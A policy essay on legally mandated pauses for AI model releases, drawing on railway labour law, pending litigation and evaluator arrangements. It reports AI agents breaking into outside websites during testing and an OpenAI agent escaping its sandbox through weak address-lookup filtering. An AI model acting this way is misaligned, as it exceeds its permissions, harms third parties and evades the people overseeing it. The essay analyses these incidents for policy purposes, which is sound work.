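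Internal deployment is the easiest to overlook, because a pause on release does not restrict it. A developer could still use the unreleased model to write software, run experiments and help build its successor. The developer would lose sales but could continue its research, so it would feel less pressure to settle than one would expect from its lost revenue. If the internal use had begun before the dispute, a rule based on actual practice might even protect that use.

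Internal use can also harm outsiders. In September 2026 AI companies disclosed that agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into outside systems during testing. These systems included government websites, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A freeze on public release would not have prevented these break-ins. If the objection is that a model might escape its developer's control, the freeze has to cover testing and other internal work too, at least where the model can reach the internet. If the objection is about what customers might do with the model, stopping internal use would add little safety and could prevent the developer from fixing the problem.

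### Florida's request for an order against OpenAI

Florida has tried to get a freeze through an ordinary lawsuit. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a state court on June 1, named OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. It accused the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and releasing it without proper safeguards. In September a federal judge sent the case back to the state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

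In a September 28 motion, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without "third-party approved safety guardrails," according to Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026). He also asked the court to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and to stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to hold users' attention. The request also covered the chatbot's humanlike manner, including its use of the first person, according to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026).

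The motion relied heavily on the conduct of OpenAI's agents. It cited their breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as well as attempted hacks of US government websites and unauthorized access to an Australian health department site. It also cited an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. According to Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, most of those investigated so far were not known to have caused real-world harm. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company wanted to work with states on policies for the entire industry, "not just one company."

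Florida argued that OpenAI had already endorsed the order, because Altman had publicly agreed earlier that month that the industry should slow down. The motion described the defendants as having asked the government "to tie them to the mast." But Altman had agreed to a slowdown that other developers were supposed to join. Florida's order would slow OpenAI and leave its rivals free to continue, which would be much worse for the company and do less for safety.

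A temporary injunction normally preserves the status quo until the court decides the case. Florida's request does so only if the status quo is a fixed set of models. But OpenAI keeps developing new models, and under the reasoning in *Shore Line* that practice might itself be the status quo. Keeping minors away from a chatbot they already use would plainly be a change. Much of what Florida calls a temporary measure is therefore what it would hope to win at the end of the case.

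Florida also has to persuade a judge before anything stops, whereas under the RLA the freeze follows automatically from the notice. In an ordinary lawsuit, a plaintiff who wants a temporary injunction generally has to show that they will probably win and that waiting would cause irreparable harm. Florida sued largely over what OpenAI told consumers and how it treated children. A judge who agreed on both points might still prefer to require honest advertising and age checks rather than halt development. The rogue agents are a stronger reason for a halt, but they have less to do with Florida's claims.

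OpenAI was already pausing the training of its most capable models when Florida filed the motion, and it decided on its own to resume on October 1. A court order would at least have required the company to satisfy someone else before resuming. The court does not seem to have ruled on the motion, which Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists as "under deliberation."

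### Who could settle an AI dispute

A railroad and a union have to reach a contract eventually, because the railroad needs crews to run its trains and the workers need wages. The union bargains for everyone in its craft, including workers who disagree with it, so one agreement can end the dispute. Many AI disputes don't have two parties like these. A developer can release a model without the consent of the people who object to it, and some of those people would never need to make a deal with the developer.

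Users do not all want the same thing. The Florida Attorney General, suing on behalf of the people of Florida, is asking a court to stop development for users' benefit, but some Floridians presumably pay for ChatGPT and would like a better version. Lau and colleagues describe a proposed class action in which four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, broke antitrust law by coordinating the September slowdown. This suit, also brought for users' benefit, gives a practical reason for legislation, since developers would have a better defense if a statute had required the pause.

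Workers may be organized, but often to bargain with their employer rather than with the AI developer. When a call center installs an AI system, for example, the union's dispute is with the call center, and the developer may know nothing about it. Rival developers understand the risks of a new model better than almost anyone, but they also gain the most from delaying it. A government may regulate the developer, buy from it and be responsible for public safety, all at the same time.

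A deployment can also affect people with no connection to the product. OpenAI's agents can harm the operators of a website they hack, even if those operators aren't OpenAI's customers. Australians whose health department site an agent entered can't vote for Florida's attorney general or for the members of Congress who might pass an AI law. The people a future model would injure may not know they have an interest in the dispute.

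This weakens the mechanism that Black relied on. The Shore Line could end the delay by making a deal with the union, because the union had the power to accept one. If ten groups can each delay a model, satisfying nine of them does not end the delay.

### Who could start a freeze

An AI law would have to decide who has standing, meaning the right to bring an objection that counts.

| Who could object | Main advantage | Main drawback |
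|---|---|---|
| Anyone who can show likely harm | People need no organization behind them | No objector can settle for the rest |
| A public official, such as an attorney general | One party can negotiate and settle | The official answers only to some voters and may have political motives |
| Organizations on an approved list | They can pay for experts and deal with developers repeatedly | Somebody has to choose the list |
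| A petition with enough signatures | Small complaints don't stop a release | A rich rival could organize one |
| A panel of citizens chosen by lot | It can include people whom no group represents | Its members need time to learn the subject |

Under the commuter-rail rules, a governor can demand an emergency board without being a party to the contract. An AI law could similarly let a few public officials start a freeze, appoint one advocate to negotiate with the developer, and let anyone submit evidence. This would be slower to help people whom officials ignore, so a petition or citizens' panel might be a useful second way to start a freeze. People abroad would still depend on their own governments to speak for them.

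Giving everyone the power to start a freeze would be a mistake, because some could use it just to gain from the delay. In *Shore Line*, the freeze protected the union even though the union was formally the side asking for a change, since it had proposed the clause against outlying assignments. By the same logic, someone could hold up a model's release just by proposing a rule against it. A competitor could benefit even if its proposal failed, because a three-month delay might let it launch first.

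Several restrictions would make this harder. The rules could require objectors to identify a specific danger, offer some evidence for it and disclose who is funding the objection. An official could screen objections within a few days, before the freeze became expensive, and reject any that repeated an earlier one without new facts. Courts often require a private party seeking a temporary injunction to post a bond, which compensates the other side if the order turns out to be wrong. A bond would deter competitors from filing frivolous objections, but it would also shut out most ordinary people, so it should apply mainly to businesses with a commercial stake.

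Rivals should still be able to give evidence. A company can report a danger for selfish reasons and still be right, and it may be the only outsider with the skill to find the problem. Letting rivals testify but not start a freeze would keep most of the benefit of their evidence and remove much of the temptation to use a freeze to delay a competitor.

A developer that expected an objection could also try to avoid the process by releasing a model early or publishing its weights before anyone had time to act. Compulsory notice would deal with early release, and a court could order the developer to withdraw a model released during the notice period. The penalty for publishing weights would have to be large enough to deter developers from doing it.

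## Whether a neutral board could judge an AI release

During a compulsory pause, someone has to run the talks and weigh the evidence, and both sides have to trust them. Railroads and unions mostly accept the neutrals appointed under the Railway Labor Act (RLA). An AI board would have a harder time earning that trust, partly because some of its work would be unlike anything a railroad mediator does.

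### How railroads and unions get their neutrals

The National Mediation Board (NMB) has three members, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. The U.S. Code's *Title 45—Railroads* sets three-year terms and allows no more than two members from the same party. Nobody who works for a union or carrier, or has a financial or other interest in one, may serve. Members stay on after their terms end until a successor takes over, and two members make a quorum.

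These rules exclude current ties but allow past ones. Linda Puchala, a member of the National Mediation Board since 2009, had been international president of a flight attendants' union and then a mediator for the board, according to SMART Union. Harry Hoglander, who joined in 2002, had been an airline captain and an officer of the pilots' union. Loren Sweatt, the chair, was a policy adviser to a House committee for 15 years, according to the board. An AI board that barred everyone who had ever worked for a developer would lose many of the people best able to test a model. It could instead make members sell their shares in AI companies and limit how many come from the industry.

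The President alone chooses the members of a Presidential Emergency Board (PEB), without Senate approval or any rule on party balance. The same conflict-of-interest rule applies to them. President Trump appointed both Long Island boards, and both recommended more for the unions than the railroad wanted to pay. This is modest evidence that a President's politics need not decide what a board recommends.

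The statute's text on GovInfo allows the arbitrators named by each side in voluntary arbitration to favor that side openly. Each side pays its own arbitrator, and the NMB pays the neutral one. If the NMB has to choose the neutral arbitrator, it must pick someone "wholly disinterested" and remove anyone who turns out not to be. A panel judging an AI release could copy this by letting the developer and the objectors each name an expert to sit with a neutral chair. The two experts would make it harder for either side to mislead a chair who knew less about the technology.

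Repeated dealings probably matter as much to a board's neutrality as its formal rules. A railroad and its unions renegotiate every few years, so a mediator who favors one side will soon need the other side's trust again. An AI board would deal with the same few developers every few months, but the objectors might change each time. Its members would then have more reason to stay on good terms with developers than with objectors. A permanent public advocate who represented objectors in every case would reduce this imbalance.

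### The President's power to dismiss them

The statute allows the President to remove an NMB member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance or ineligibility. On October 8, 2025, a White House official dismissed Deirdre Hamilton, a Biden appointee, in a one-sentence email that gave no reason. Her term had ended in June, but she had stayed on because she had no successor.

Hamilton sued in February 2026. Her complaint, *Hamilton v. Scavino* (2026), describes releasing parties from mediation as potentially the NMB's most significant power. The NMB had used that power only four times in her nearly four years there. Her case relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that let Congress protect members of some independent agencies from dismissal.

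The Supreme Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. The case concerned a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which makes rules for businesses and sues those that break the law. The majority held that the President must be free to dismiss officials who exercise executive power, because they exercise it on his behalf. In a separate case the same day, the Court upheld protection against dismissal for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

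The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concluded that similar protections at dozens of other agencies appear to be "on precarious legal footing." The NMB's protection looks weak because it can issue regulations, and the Court counts issuing regulations that govern private parties as executive power. The Court later declined to hear a challenge by Gwynne Wilcox, a dismissed member of the National Labor Relations Board, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter*.

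In July the IAM Union thanked Hamilton for her service and warned that political interference would undermine confidence in bargaining. It said the Supreme Court's decision had made her dismissal possible, although she was dismissed almost nine months earlier.

The National Mediation Board's *Organization Chart Effective July 1, 2026* (2026) shows Hamilton's seat still empty. The remaining members were Sweatt, a Republican, and Puchala, a Democrat. If either departed, the board would lack a quorum. Unless the members had delegated the power in advance, nobody could then release a union from mediation, and the old contract terms would stay in force. The board's *FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025) reports that the agency also cut staff in 2025.

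A President with this power is a bigger problem for an AI board than for a railroad board. The federal government is usually an outsider in a dispute over train drivers' pay, but in the Fable 5 dispute, the President's Commerce Secretary was one of the two parties. The President could immediately fire a board member who ruled against the Commerce Department.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a quorum, or a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party. But a President can leave the minority seats empty. *USPS nominations test the future of bipartisan boards* (Heckman and Wagner, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the administration had nominated only Republicans as postal governors, although the law caps the number from one party. A President could also leave an AI board without a quorum, which would block a model that needed the board's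 approval but release one that could go ahead if the board failed to act.

A board that only investigated and reported would have a better legal claim to independence. The Supreme Court left open the possibility of protecting officials who exercise no executive power from dismissal, and cited an earlier case that treated investigation as something Congress could assign to its own committees. But the claim is far from safe. In November 2026 a judge upheld the dismissal of a member of the National Transportation Safety Board, as Moore (2026) reported in *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim*. That agency is best known for investigating accidents and recommending safety measures, but it also rules on appeals from pilots who lose their licenses, so a board without that power might fare better.

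### Mediation, fact-finding and acceptable risk

An AI board might have to help the two sides reach a deal, find out what the model can do, or decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Railroad boards often combine these jobs. Emergency Board No. 254 heard two days of evidence on the Long Island dispute, met informally with the parties right after the hearing to try to settle it, and then chose between their final offers. It reported that the parties' candor in those meetings was useful.

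Combining the jobs of mediator and fact-finder is riskier with AI, because a mediator has to keep secrets and some AI secrets are too dangerous to keep. A union can privately admit that it would accept a smaller raise, and nobody is hurt if the mediator never repeats it. If a developer privately admits that its model can help someone build a biological weapon, the mediator can't responsibly keep quiet. The FRONTIER Act would similarly require auditors to report the most serious dangers. But a developer that expected a mediator to report its admissions would make fewer of them. The mediator and the fact-finder should therefore be different people, and the developer should know which one it is talking to.

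Mediation also works best when almost any compromise is better than a fight. A railroad offering a 3 percent raise and a union asking for 5 can both accept 4. But a developer might put the chance that its model will contribute to a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, while its critics put it at 1 in 10. The ordinary average is about 1 in 20, which is close to the critics' figure. The geometric mean, which treats every tenfold difference as an equal step, is about 1 in 316. The two midpoints differ by a factor of about 16, and being in the middle does not make either more likely to be correct.

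Better evidence might narrow that gap, but it wouldn't show how much risk is acceptable. As Sexton puts it, calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact." Even if everyone agreed that a model would slightly raise the chance of a deadly cyberattack and also help hospitals repair their software, they could still disagree about whether to release it.

Emergency boards judge what is reasonable largely by looking at other contracts, and no comparable agreements exist for catastrophic risk. How much risk to accept is a political choice, so Congress should set the limit in advance and an official who answers to voters should apply it. Khan, in a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that OpenAI's plan makes several duties depend on "severe risk" without defining the term. If Congress passed a law that vague, the fact-finders would be making the political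 choice.

This division of work also fits the *Slaughter* ruling fairly well. The official who can block a release would answer to the President. The board would have a stronger claim to protection from removal because it would only report on the model and could not block a release. The official could still ignore the board's findings, but would have to do so publicly if the law required the board to publish them.

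### What the two sides could bargain over

A mediator could still help before that final decision, because the two sides don't have to agree on how large a risk is to agree on precautions. They could negotiate who gets the model first, how closely the developer watches for misuse, and which uses it forbids. Anthropic and federal officials ended the Fable 5 dispute in roughly this way, without agreeing on how dangerous the model had been.

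Disagreement about risk can make a deal easier. Suppose a developer promises to withdraw its model if an independent tester gets past the safeguards within ninety days, and withdrawal would cost $500 million. If the developer thinks the chance of this is 1 percent, it would expect the promise to cost $5 million on average. Critics who think the chance is 30 percent would value the promise much more, so they might drop a demand for a longer delay in return. If the developer refused to make such a promise, that would be some evidence that it doubts its safeguards.

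The condition that triggers a withdrawal has to appear before serious harm does, as a failed safeguard test can. Withdrawal must also be possible, which rules out this sort of bargain for a model whose weights anyone can download. The mediator should refuse to help with a deal that exceeds the legal limit on risk, even if every party agrees to it.

### Government testers

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, already evaluates frontier models, so it is the obvious candidate to find the facts. But Sexton puts its budget at $15 million and reports broad agreement that it is understaffed. If five developers each released four models a year and CAISI spent its whole budget testing them, it would have $750,000 per model to cover staff, equipment and repeat tests.

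Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year, a figure that the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, has also proposed. In the same example, that would fund about $5 million of work on each model. The extra money would help, but Khan points out that researchers still have no agreed way to measure some of the most important dangers, including loss of control over a model. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the missing tests with the companies whose models it is supposed to evaluate.

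CAISI's other weakness is that it belongs to the Commerce Department, which was a party to the Fable dispute. Its reports would be more credible if its director had a fixed term and could publish without the Secretary's approval. A determined President might override these rules, but doing so would be noticeable.

Khan thinks that because there are so few frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. It would probably be faster, but whether it would be more independent depends on whether the government is a party to the dispute.

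### Private auditors

Private auditors would have worse incentives than labor arbitrators do. A railroad and a union usually must both agree on an arbitrator, so an arbitrator known for favoring either side loses work. An AI auditor whom the developer chooses and pays needs to please only the developer. Sexton warns that badly designed rules could turn such auditors into rubber stamps.

The RLA's payment rule suggests a remedy. Developers could pay a fee into a public fund, which would pay an auditor they did not choose. The government could offer a list of qualified firms and let the developer and a public advocate each strike names, much as parties often do in ordinary labor arbitration. An auditor would then need a reputation for fairness with both.

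Private auditors would still find it harder than CAISI to obtain classified information about attackers, and a new firm would need time to understand a developer's systems. Changing auditors often would keep them from getting too close to a developer, but would repeat that delay each time. A five-year appointment that the developer could not end early might be a reasonable compromise.

### Evaluators inside the companies

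Some outside evaluators already work closely with developers, under terms that have changed quickly. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's published account (METR, 2026), so someone who objected to the release could fairly doubt that account.

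The newer agreements are better on this point. On October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

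| Arrangement | Access | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning | Under a nondisclosure agreement | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Six staff with access like an employee's | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Anthropic has no veto |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, November 2026 | Within a scope agreed with each assessor | OpenAI can remove confidential information | Independent, but OpenAI can ask for delays |

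METR has more access and broader rights to publish than Anthropic's other evaluators. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits METR's access but not the authority behind it, because Anthropic invited METR in, whereas a bank can't tell its regulator to leave.

Redactions can still prevent readers from checking a reviewer's reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. But when METR assessed in November 2026 how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its conclusions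 and criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for understating the acceleration, but readers had to take much of its reasoning on trust.

For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026), METR read five passages that Anthropic had left out of the public version of a risk report, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark every place where nonpublic evidence had influenced its conclusions. That is good practice for a public report, but someone contesting a release needs to be able to challenge the evidence itself. A board could let the objectors' expert read the unredacted report under a duty of secrecy, as courts often do with trade secrets.

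Full access doesn't remove the need for judgment either. When METR tried to estimate how long a software task Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated certain behavior by the model. Two honest evaluators could run the same test and report different figures, so a board would have to hear from both and ask what each had assumed.

Embedded evaluators are probably the best current source of facts about unreleased models, because they can follow a model for months instead of first seeing it days before launch. They are less suited to chairing a dispute about it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as a way to confirm or add to the evidence for safety claims. An objector may want someone to investigate a danger that the developer never mentioned, which could fall outside the agreed scope.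 A law could let the board call embedded evaluators as witnesses and protect their access if they gave unwelcome testimony.

### Choosing between final offers

If bargaining failed, an AI board could use final-offer selection, as the second board does in commuter rail disputes. Suppose a developer and a public advocate agree on a model's safeguards, but not on how many days cybersecurity teams should have the model before the public gets it. The developer offers 30 days and the advocate asks for 120. If the board privately thinks 60 is right, it will choose the developer's offer, which is closer. The advocate would have won by asking for 80. In this case, both sides have a reason to make moderate offers, and either result is tolerable.

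In practice neither side would know the board's preferred number. Suppose both think it is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 90 days, and the advocate asks for 90. A developer that offers 30 wins half the time and waits 60 days on average. Offering 45 would raise its chance of winning to five in eight and offering 15 would lower it to three in eight, but either offer would raise its average wait to about 62 days.

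A developer that cares only about the average outcome should therefore stop conceding at 30, and by the same reasoning the advocate should stop at 90. A side that badly wants to avoid losing will concede more. Clear published criteria would also bring the offers closer, because both sides could better predict the board's view. If they knew the board's number would be between 50 and 70, the same calculation would give offers of 50 and 70.

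The method works much worse when the safeguards themselves are in dispute. Suppose the model is very good at finding flaws in software, and the two sides submit these offers.

| Term | Developer's offer | Advocate's offer | What the board would prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | In 14 days | In one year | In 60 days |
| Early access for cybersecurity teams | None | None | At once |
| Monitoring for misuse | Only after a complaint | Continuous | Continuous |

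The developer's offer would let attackers use the model before defenders had prepared. The advocate's offer would leave defenders without it for a year, during which another developer might release something just as powerful. The board can see a safer plan but can't choose it. Emergency Board No. 254 had a similar problem with the railroad proposals it liked. But a poor choice in that dispute could cost money or cause a strike, and the parties could correct it in the next contract.

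Both sides could submit bad offers in good faith. A developer that thinks the danger is imaginary will consider a two-week wait generous, an advocate who expects a disaster will consider a year short, and each will expect a sensible board to agree. If the board could choose separately on each term, it could combine the developer's release date with the advocate's demand for continuous monitoring, but it could not add early access for defenders, because neither side offered it.

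The board could instead reject both offers and ask for new ones. But if the model stayed offline in the meantime, an advocate who wanted delay could keep submitting offers the board had to reject. A better rule would set minimum safeguards before either side made an offer. An offer that fell short would automatically lose to one that met the minimum, which would give each side a strong reason to comply. If both fell short, the board would need the power to write its own terms, as an ordinary arbitrator can.

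## How long a pause could last and what would follow it

A board that writes its own terms for an AI release needs time to draft them, and testers need time to examine the model. But a long enough pause could leave the model out of date.

### The Act's clocks at the pace of AI

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many standard tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, Epoch reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best score would rise by 14 × *d*/365 points during a wait of *d* days. The table applies this formula to three waits under the Railway Labor Act (RLA).

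The last column doubles the rate because METR, in its November assessment of Anthropic, estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Wait | Where the RLA uses it | Gain at 14 points a year | Gain at 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Cooling-off period after mediation | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 60 days | Usual delay with an emergency board | 2.3 | 4.6 |
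| 240 days | Two boards on a commuter railroad | 9.2 | 18.4 |

New Jersey Transit's almost five years in mediation would correspond to nearly 70 points even at the slower rate.

The calculation is rough. The top score jumps when a company releases a better model, so any sixty-day period might bring no gain or a large one. A point also doesn't represent a fixed amount of danger, since a model could become much better at hacking while its overall score barely moved. METR's finding covered one company and a narrower range of tasks, so applying it to the whole index is a guess.

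The table also shows how far the field might move during a pause. It doesn't show how much progress the pause would prevent, because a law that holds back one model's release still lets that developer and all its rivals continue their research.

### Pauses that developers chose

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent meant to look up information got out of its sandbox, a closed environment for training and testing. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, explains that the agent exploited weak filtering of internet address lookups to reach a public chatbot outside. An automated monitor raised the alarm within fifteen minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

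OpenAI stopped training its newest models, evaluating them, and running them with tools, but ChatGPT stayed available. The pause, which the company announced on September 25, lasted eleven days and ended on October 1. OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the escape had happened. Its frontier training now has no live internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that this was the company's second pause in three months. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) had described an earlier one in August, also after a model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI improved its security after the earlier escape, but *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the improvements were insufficient. A developer that decides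 for itself when to end a pause can easily end it too soon, even in good faith.

On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no incident had prompted the delay. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. The company continued its other research during the delay.

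*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei promised, as an experiment, that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. He wants a law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a complete halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable."

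Outsiders cannot rely on promises like these because a company can change them. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made this criticism of Anthropic's earlier, temporary slowdown. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and thought companies still weren't using the extra time to put serious controls in place.

### How much these pauses slow AI

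The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has modeled both of Anthropic's measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week delay to the training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two to three weeks of delay.

The effect is so small mainly because the model assumes that research continues. Anthropic's staff can keep running smaller experiments with the models they already have, so the delayed run should start with better methods than it would have had in November. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. All of these figures also depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI will speed up AI research.

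The 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept it up, because it would apply again to each new model. Dewi Gould and J Bostock ran the same group's forecasting model separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). They found a delay longer than the wait itself but still thought the delay too short, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

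An alternative to a waiting period is to limit the computing power used to make models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies shift most of their computing power from that work to serving customers and doing safety research.

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
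| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 15 percent cap on computing power for capabilities research | A rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration in AI | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

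Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the 60- to 90-day wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even the cap may not be enough, since Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover.

The mathematician Olle Häggström criticized the 14-day promise more bluntly. He had compared Amodei's September proposals to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

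Amodei compares the length of a pause with the gap between competitors. He called six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). RogerDearnaley, commenting on that post, added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Neither point contradicts the forecast, because six weeks can erase a large part of a company's lead while barely changing when the field reaches a dangerous capability.

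### Slowing progress and gaining time to test

For a disputed release, the 2-to-3-day estimate matters less than it seems. Anthropic's security engineers have the full six weeks to protect the next model's weights before training starts. If a board holds a finished model for sixty days, testers likewise get sixty days with it, even if research elsewhere doesn't slow.

The estimate matters much more for problems that researchers must solve before AI reaches a dangerous level. If AI reaches that level only three days later, they have only three more days to find a solution. A release pause therefore suits a dispute over whether a particular model's safeguards work, but does little for someone who thinks the whole field is moving too fast.

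annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a rule meant mainly to guarantee testing. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights. It could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90.

The developer could keep training the model during the pause. If the rule stopped training too, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. They would also keep finding better methods during the pause, and could apply them all at once when training resumed.

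### What happens when the clock runs out

A pause can end with the parties free to act, automatic approval, a binding decision or a new law. Under the Railway Labor Act, both sides become free to act. OpenAI's plan would also free the developer to act if the government missed its deadline.

A developer can release its model after either automatic approval or the end of a waiting period, but automatic approval treats the reviewer's silence as consent. The developer might later argue in a lawsuit that the government had approved the model. If the waiting period just expires, nobody has approved the model, and the developer remains responsible for what it releases. That is a good reason to avoid automatic approval when an understaffed agency may not have examined the model.

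A binding decision settles the dispute, at least for a time, as the 1963 arbitration award did for the diesel firemen. Legislation can do the same. Congress imposed the 2022 freight contracts within days because an emergency board had already supplied the terms. Congress would be much slower if it had to work out technical terms for an AI model on its own. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the Tolkien character who takes a full day to say hello to another tree.

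### The waiting period for mergers

American merger law combines a short wait with a binding decision by a court. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then generally wait thirty days before completing it. The agencies can end the wait early if they see no problem.

If one of the agencies wants to look more closely, it sends a second request, a demand for much more information. The companies must then wait until thirty days after they have substantially complied. The agencies send second requests in only a small percentage of cases, but a full investigation often takes most of a year.

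When the wait ends, the companies may merge unless the government has persuaded a court to stop them. The agency therefore has to bring the case and support it with evidence. It can still challenge the merger later, because the end of the waiting period isn't an approval.

An AI law could copy several of these features. Most models would be subject only to the short wait, and the longer one would start only after the developer had handed over what the reviewer had asked for. But a reviewer could prolong the wait by asking for too much, so the law would need to limit these requests.

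The comparison with mergers has a serious weakness. A court can order merged companies to separate, however difficult and costly that is, but it can't undo the publication of a model's weights.

### How each default affects bargaining

The rule for what happens when the pause ends affects what both sides offer before then. Suppose releasing a model is worth $2 million a day to its developer, and twenty days of the pause remain. The table shows the most the developer should pay for extra safeguards in return for releasing the model today.

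| What happens after twenty days | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|
| The developer may release the model | 20 × $2 million = $40 million |
| An official decides, with a 30 percent chance of a further 100-day block | $40 million + 0.3 × 100 × $2 million = $100 million |
| The model stays blocked until the government approves it, which the developer expects to take another 200 days | 220 × $2 million = $440 million |

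Objectors have the opposite incentives. If the developer will soon be free to release the model, objectors should accept almost any useful safeguard while they still have something to trade. If the model stays blocked until somebody approves it, objectors who want no release at all have no reason to settle.

Freedom to act after a pause also works differently for AI than for railroads, where both sides have a reason to avoid a strike. When an AI pause ends, the developer can do what it wanted from the beginning, so the objectors need something to replace the threat of a strike, such as the right to seek a court order.

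Automatic approval may make reviewers more cautious than legislators intended. An official who expects to be blamed for a disaster might reject a model on the last day because the tests aren't finished, or press the developer to withdraw its application and refile. Merging companies sometimes withdraw and refile voluntarily to give an agency another thirty days and avoid a second request.

The parties could be less willing to make concessions if they expect an official to impose a binding decision, as can happen with arbitration in labor disputes. If the last step is legislation, the developer will settle only if it thinks Congress might act, because otherwise it expects to be free to release.

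### Developers outside the pause

A pause that covers one developer mostly helps its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer might prefer everyone slowing down to everyone racing, but each does better by racing whatever the others do, so they all race.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a coordinated slowdown.

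A law that applied to every developer selling in the United States would remove the domestic part of the problem, but it wouldn't bind Chinese developers at home. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If American research stopped completely during a pause and Chinese research continued, a 240-day pause (about eight months) could use up all of a lead at the short end of that range, and a 60-day pause would use up between a sixth and a third of the lead.

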